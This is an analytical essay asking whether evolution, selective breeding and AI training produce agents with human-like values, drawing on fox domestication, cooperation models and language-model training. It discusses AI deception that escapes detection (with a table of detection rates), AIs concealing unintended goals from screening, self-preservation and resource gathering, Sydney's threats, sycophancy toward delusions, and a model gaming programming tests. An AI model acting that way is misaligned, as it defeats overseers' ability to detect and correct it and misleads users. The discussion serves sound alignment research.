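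Sotala seems right that "selected for fitness" is loose shorthand, but the argument doesn't depend on that phrase. A taste for sugar spread because people who had it left more descendants, and people kept the taste after it stopped having that effect. His point is a stronger objection to confident predictions of how far an AI would drift. People today can still understand what Homer's characters want, so human motives have not changed beyond recognition. Even if natural selection has no target that humans could have missed, developers do have aims, and an AI can fail to share them.

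### Contraception and children

*Thou Art Godshatter* observes that people have no instinctive aversion to condoms. Sotala doubts that contraception was much of a break with the past, because people have long limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, people weigh children against other things much as they always have. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of those polled neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 per cent had children or wanted them.

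Critics answer that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because by the time a child is born, the mother has already faced the dangers of pregnancy and used a great deal of energy on it. They also point out that a man who wanted to spread his genes could have dozens of children through sperm banks with little effort, but the banks have to pay their donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A lot of people want kids*. Hardly anyone donates by post, although one of Sotala's readers put the cost at about $125 a time with a one in ten chance of pregnancy, or roughly $1,250 per pregnancy.

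Sotala answers that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. That explains why men do not donate, but it also fits the argument, which predicts that an agent that wants what helped its ancestors will ignore a better way of spreading its genes, even one it fully understands.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, leaving the child's personality unchanged and protecting it from every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes. Their prediction seems plausible, though the technology does not exist.

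Even so, wanting children is a much closer proxy for fitness than wanting sugar. The calculation with 0.9 and 0.3 leaves out this difference because it counts drift as either present or absent. An AI whose goals were as close to its developers' aims as parental love is to fitness would be very different from one that had learned only to get approval.

### Do human numbers show that evolution succeeded?

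Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that only humans' fitness score matters, not what they think about fitness. He gives humans a score of more than 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and we have not found any.

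One reader objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large total numbers of organisms. The spread of such a gene can even shrink a population. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. Non-carriers leave 1.1 offspring each when the gene is rare, but would leave only 0.9 when nearly everyone has it. The gene still takes over, because carriers always do better. Each animal then leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 offspring, and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a generation.

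Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that ruins its species eventually dies out. The reader answered that selection within species is far more powerful. He also thought Cannell was choosing the objective after seeing the result, which would make every search count as a success.

Katja Grace, who defended a link between coherence and goals, suggests even more broadly than Cannell that natural selection favours anything that tends to exist and persist, and that humanity may do extremely well by this standard if it spreads to other galaxies. One response is that the history of life fits many objectives equally well. Selection might be for copies of DNA, for copies of the same information in any material, or for continued existence of any sort. If people one day moved their minds into computers, the future would be a great success by some of these measures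 and a complete failure by others. We cannot tell from history which objective is the true one, so the weighting problem applies to evolution's objective as well as its products, and the useful question is which objective most resembles what AI developers are trying to do.

It is also unclear whether caring only about fitness would have made humans more numerous, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out. Yudkowsky himself says that somebody who tried to maximise fitness without modern biology would do it badly. A collection of simpler wants may have worked better for most of human history.

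The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because as far as we know no other species has reached the stage at which the danger would arise. The size of the human population is better evidence that drift need not be disastrous straight away, but the third step of the argument already allows for a long period in which proxies work well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to drift further from fitness as technology gives them more choices. Cannell responds to this sort of prediction that anyone who has to appeal to future technology has conceded that history does not support them. Cannell seems right that history has not yet proved the prediction, but that does not make it less likely.

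Populations can also recover from drift in a way that may not apply to AI. Groups that have more children make up a larger share of later generations, so selection may gradually favour people who want bigger families. This takes many generations, whereas AI developers would have to make the correction while they still had control. Cannell accepts that his comparison with a whole species fails if a single AI takes over the world quickly. He likens that to one medieval person suddenly gaining magical powers, because that person's wishes might be nothing like the average person's.

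### When the understanding arrived

Humans evolved their wants long before anyone could think about fitness. Darwin published his theory less than two centuries ago, so selection has had only a few generations to favour people who want fitness for its own sake. A gene that made people care about the concept would have had no effect before they had the concept. The human case therefore shows that agents do not automatically change their wants when they learn where those wants came from. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that understands the objective while training is still shaping its goals.

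Language models are closer to that second situation. They usually learn a great deal from text about what people want before developers start training them with rewards. That training can then strengthen the intended goal, whereas our ancestors never had fitness as a goal that evolution could strengthen. But the training can also strengthen rival goals that fit the same data, such as getting users to say that they have been helped, which *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* mentions.

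*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like selective breeding, because breeders have a purpose, can watch the animals, and can stop breeding from those that bite. Defenders of the argument from human evolution reply that this comparison leaves out a later change in circumstances, since a very capable AI might gain the power to rearrange the world around it and a dog never does. Developers cannot easily test how an AI would behave with that much power, because they would have to give it the power or convince it that it had it.

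## Should optimised agents be expected to have human-like values?

Selection and training do not by themselves give an agent human-like values, such as sympathy, fairness and honesty. Selection produced bacteria, sea turtles and octopuses, and as far as anyone knows, none of them cares about fairness. An AI could still come to share our values if it faced the pressures that made humans cooperate, if it learned as children do, or if it learned from what people have written. Human writing looks the most promising because a network can learn a great deal from it about what people value, though it is less certain that the network will value the same things.

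### When selection favours cooperation

Vampire bats that have fed often regurgitate blood for members of their group that have not, which can save them from starving. Selection can favour this if the bats meet often enough. Suppose two bats can each give the other a meal whenever they meet. Giving a meal costs c, receiving one is worth b, and after every meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again, so they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. If each keeps giving for as long as the other does, each gains (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A bat that takes the first meal and gives nothing gains b, but its partner then stops giving. Sharing is therefore better than cheating if:

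w > c/b

If receiving a meal helps a bat four times as much as giving one harms it, sharing benefits the giver on average whenever the bats have more than a 25 per cent chance of meeting again.

Help between relatives follows a similar rule, with relatedness in place of w. In some bacteria that grow in long chains, roughly every tenth cell stops reproducing and supplies the others with nitrogen. The cells are copies of one another, so their relatedness is 1, and the sacrifice can spread if the others gain more than the cell loses.

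These bacteria cooperate without wanting anything, so cooperation among agents does not show that they care about each other. Animals that do have social motives usually direct them at only certain partners. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop but attack other troops. Male lions tolerate their own cubs but often kill those of rivals, and these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. Octopuses are flexibly intelligent but mostly live alone, so such intelligence can evolve with few social motives.

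### Would competition make AIs selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AIs would favour selfish ones. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before disputing it. The argument relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

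Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to spread because they have more options. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody will notice. Similarly, an AI that a business cannot run without will probably last longer than one it can easily switch off.

Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind human cooperation would protect us. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer. In the bats' formula, once the benefit b is smaller than the cost c, helping is not worthwhile even if the two are certain to meet again. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship is unlikely to protect us either, since we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Groups of cooperating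 AIs might outcompete groups of selfish ones, but they might do better still without human members.

What humans can offer an AI depends on what we control as well as how clever we are. While people own the power stations and decide which AIs to run, even a far more capable AI could gain a lot by cooperating. But it would be cooperating for what it gets in return, not because it shares our values, and it might stop as soon as it could manage without us.

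Hendrycks argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI's moral reasoning would protect us, as some people hope, only if reasoning can reveal moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knows them will act on them. An AI that concluded it should create as much pleasure as possible might replace people with machines that feel more pleasure using the same energy. People often fail to do what they know is right, and an AI might too.

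### Breeders and wild animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from reproducing, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient under selection as harsh as any in the wild. The traits that selection favours therefore depend on who or what does the selecting, and Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection.

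AI development differs from blind natural selection in several ways. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly makes small modifications. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so an AI can inherit features from many lineages. Above all, people predict what a change will do and choose which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and they think current AI meets this standard. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

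A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI weapons for being deadly. When people control an AI's reproduction, it gets the traits those people want, which may be quite different from the values of humanity as a whole.

Competition between companies could also produce AIs that no individual developer wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, and regulators and courts can punish carelessness. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

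They recognise that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its designers do not fully understand how it works. Early farmers did not understand heredity either, and they still bred useful crops and animals, although some of their potatoes turned poisonous. The comparison is fair, but a farmer soon finds out that a potato is poisonous, whereas customers may stay for years with an AI that gives pleasing but false answers.

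Whether domestication works therefore depends partly on how often selectors notice a bad trait. For example, suppose that in each round of development, deceptive AIs attract 10 per cent more customers than honest ones, and companies copy each type in proportion to its customers. Developers also detect and withdraw a fixed share q of the deceptive systems each round. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − q) per round.

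| Share of deceptive systems detected each round | Deceptive systems for each honest one after 20 rounds, starting from equal numbers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.08 |

Deception spreads if developers detect less than about 9 per cent of it each round, and declines if they detect more. Hendrycks and his critics could agree on this calculation and still disagree about whether deception will spread, because they differ on how well companies, customers and regulators will detect it.

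An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. They are right that selection for selfishness over many generations would not explain this. But unintended goals can also come from a single training run, as in CoinRun, and screening would then remove the AIs that reveal such goals and keep those that conceal them. Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that their argument does not rule out disasters of this kind. They also set aside the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since that argument does not depend on natural selection.

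They agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could favour selfish AIs if AIs "went feral", copying themselves with some variation and competing for computing time and money without human supervision. AIs that deliberately designed their successors would be different, because their foresight would replace blind selection. That is only mildly reassuring, since these AIs would presumably select for what they wanted rather than what we want.

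### Friendly foxes

The best-known experiment on breeding for friendliness began in Novosibirsk in 1959. According to Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev believed that tamability, more than any other quality, determined how well an animal would adapt to living among people. He and his colleagues started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms and bred those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females bred in each generation.

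By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The researchers called these foxes the elite. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that they made up 2 per cent of that generation and about 70 per cent much later. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* reports that 18 per cent of the foxes were extremely tame by the tenth generation.

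Some of Belyaev's foxes already tended to be tame when he began, so his experiment doesn't show that ten generations are enough to turn a wild animal into a friendly one. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada that had bred them since the late nineteenth century. Visitors had found those foxes unusually friendly, and docile foxes seemed to produce more young, so farmers may have favoured tameness without trying to. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia. When Belyaev tried to breed tameness into wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

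Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the beginning, disputes this criticism. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she accepts that a few fur-farm foxes, under 10 per cent, were not very fearful or aggressive. *Human Social Evolution* likewise describes most of the original foxes as fearful, aggressive or both. So breeding changed the population's behaviour a great deal, even if it worked by making existing tendencies more common.

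It is less clear that tameness brought other traits. Popular accounts say that the tame foxes developed floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, as many domestic animals have. Lord and colleagues found curly tails in 9 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, white patches in 12 and 1 per cent, and ears that were slow to stand up in 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. The white patches and slow ears had already appeared in Canada, and chance alone could produce differences of this size in such small breeding populations. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, calls their criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. If such side effects are real, people who select an AI for one kind of good behaviour should also expect changes they did not select for.

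Breeding for behaviour also leaves open why an animal behaves that way. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* recounts that researchers have attributed tameness to less fear, less aggression, weaker reactions to stress, stronger social attachment, and poorer hearing and eyesight. A fox could let a hand come near for any of these reasons, just as a maze agent could head for a door because it was a door or because it was red. The elite foxes sought human company, so they probably had some attachment to people. A fox that merely tolerated the hand might have differed from its ancestors mainly in being less easily frightened.

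Most of a domestic animal's other motives seem to survive domestication. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* explains that domestication usually changes how readily an animal performs a behaviour, and rarely removes or replaces behaviours natural to its species. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of humans, the birds became calmer but were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust.

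Supporters of the comparison between AI training and selective breeding find dogs fairly reassuring. Over thousands of years, dogs have developed weaker stress responses than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But even they doubt that we could safely give a dog unlimited power. It might want affectionate owners who never stopped playing, and replace us with something closer to that ideal. A dog can love people without caring about justice, privacy or other things people value that have nothing to do with dogs.

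### Learning as people learn

Pope compares AI training with lifetime learning rather than with evolution. He and Alex Turner have argued that people are the best evidence we have about how values form. People come to care deeply about democracy or their own grandmother, though their genes specify neither, so learning must somehow attach motives to concepts acquired from experience. If that can happen in a brain, it might also happen in an artificial network.

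Studying how children learn values would give us far more evidence than the single case of human evolution, because every child is a separate instance of learning. We can see how values differ between families and cultures, and which experiences change them.

Steven Byrnes replies that innate social drives account for much of how humans develop their values. Genes can make a baby enjoy being held, look at faces or feel distressed when someone else cries without specifying any particular person. Experience then connects these reactions to particular people, and later to ideas about how to treat them. On this view, an AI with brain-like learning would not become kind unless developers built in something that served the same function as those drives.

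The drives could matter even if they make no difference in training. Suppose a child and a robot both learn by repeating whatever has felt rewarding. Keeping a toy is worth 1 to each of them, and an adult's praise for sharing it is worth 2. The child also feels bad when its playmate cries, which lowers the value of keeping the toy by 2, to −1. When an adult is watching, both of them share. When nobody is watching, sharing is worth 0, so the child still shares but the robot keeps the toy. Anyone who judged them only by their supervised behaviour would think they had learned the same value.

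Evidence from eight billion people cannot settle this disagreement, because nearly all of them have broadly similar drives. We can learn a lot from them about the effects of upbringing, but very little about how the same upbringing would affect a learner without those drives. People with psychopathic traits, who feel unusually little guilt or sympathy, are a partial exception. They often understand moral rules well, which suggests that growing up among people does not make everyone care about others.

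Evidence from other animals supports Byrnes here. Octopuses learn quickly without becoming sociable, and no one noticed fruit flies becoming friendlier to each other when researchers bred them to learn faster. The foxes may be better evidence, because the tame and ordinary ones belong to the same species. Lord and colleagues report that the selected foxes have inherited differences in social development, including the timing of the period when young foxes form social bonds. So what a fox learns to feel about humans seems to depend partly on what it has inherited.

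However, some human drives are unkind. It can feel good to humiliate a rival, take revenge or get away with a lie, and parents spend years working against such rewards. Developers have more freedom than parents because they can choose what to reward, so in principle they could train an AI to be kinder than any person. But they can reward only what they or their software can detect, so an AI might learn only to look kind, as the robot did.

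This makes Turner and Pope's claim persuasive as an account of what learning can do, but weaker as a forecast. Humans are evidence that a learner can come to value things its genome could not have specified, but not that a learner with different built-in rewards will come to value the same things.

### Learning from human writing

Language models first learn to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it about what people wanted, feared, admired and regretted. A network that predicts this text well has to represent many human concepts. A current model can explain inclusive fitness clearly and list what people would like in an ideal dog. Dogs have no such list in their genes, so breeders had to work with whatever variation happened to affect behaviour, whereas developers can start with a network that already represents human welfare in detail.

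Most organisms, such as bacteria, provide no evidence about whether learning from human text gives an agent human values, because they don't learn from text. They do show that a long period of optimisation isn't enough to produce human values, so any that a language model has must come from its data or from later training.

A network can learn about a value without adopting it, though. To predict novels, speeches and arguments on the internet, it has to predict cruel and dishonest characters as well as good ones, and it can then imitate any of them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for threatening and pleading with its users. This behaviour was human-like, but it wasn't what the developers wanted.

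After this first stage, developers train the model to behave like a particular kind of assistant. Some researchers think of this as selecting a persona from the many that the network can imitate. Small, consistent errors in what developers reward could have a large effect on which persona they get. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is initially nine times as likely to act as a sincere helper as to act as a flatterer, and that training rewards ten answers, each of which a flatterer is twice as likely as a helper to give. If training shifts the odds as Bayes' rule would, they move by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the flatterer becomes about 114 times as likely as the helper. Real training need not follow this rule exactly.

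Something like this may happen when a distressed user tells a chatbot about a delusion. Models can often recognise that the belief is irrational, and developers have trained them to question it gently. But models sometimes agree with it instead, probably because training has also rewarded them for pleasing users. Human writing includes both kind friends and anxious flatterers, so a model's knowledge of people can support either response.

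Human writing contains many different sets of values. If developers had trained language models in the 1960s, their training text would have been full of that decade's prejudices about race, sex and homosexuality. Today's text presumably has faults that later generations will find just as obvious. A model could therefore be very human-like and still have values that most people would reject on reflection.

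It is also unclear how long the values last under further training. The model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's programming tests, for example, also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Few people would change so broadly after learning to exploit a faulty exam. This suggests that good behaviour can be less stable in a model than in a person. But developers may also find it easier to restore, since further training can change many kinds of behaviour at once.

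Competition affects language models too. Human writing gives developers a large range of characters to choose from, including many that are honest and considerate. That is a better starting point than Belyaev had with his foxes, or than evolution had. Developers still have to decide which versions of a model to keep, and if a company keeps whichever one its customers rate most highly, it may be selecting for flattery.
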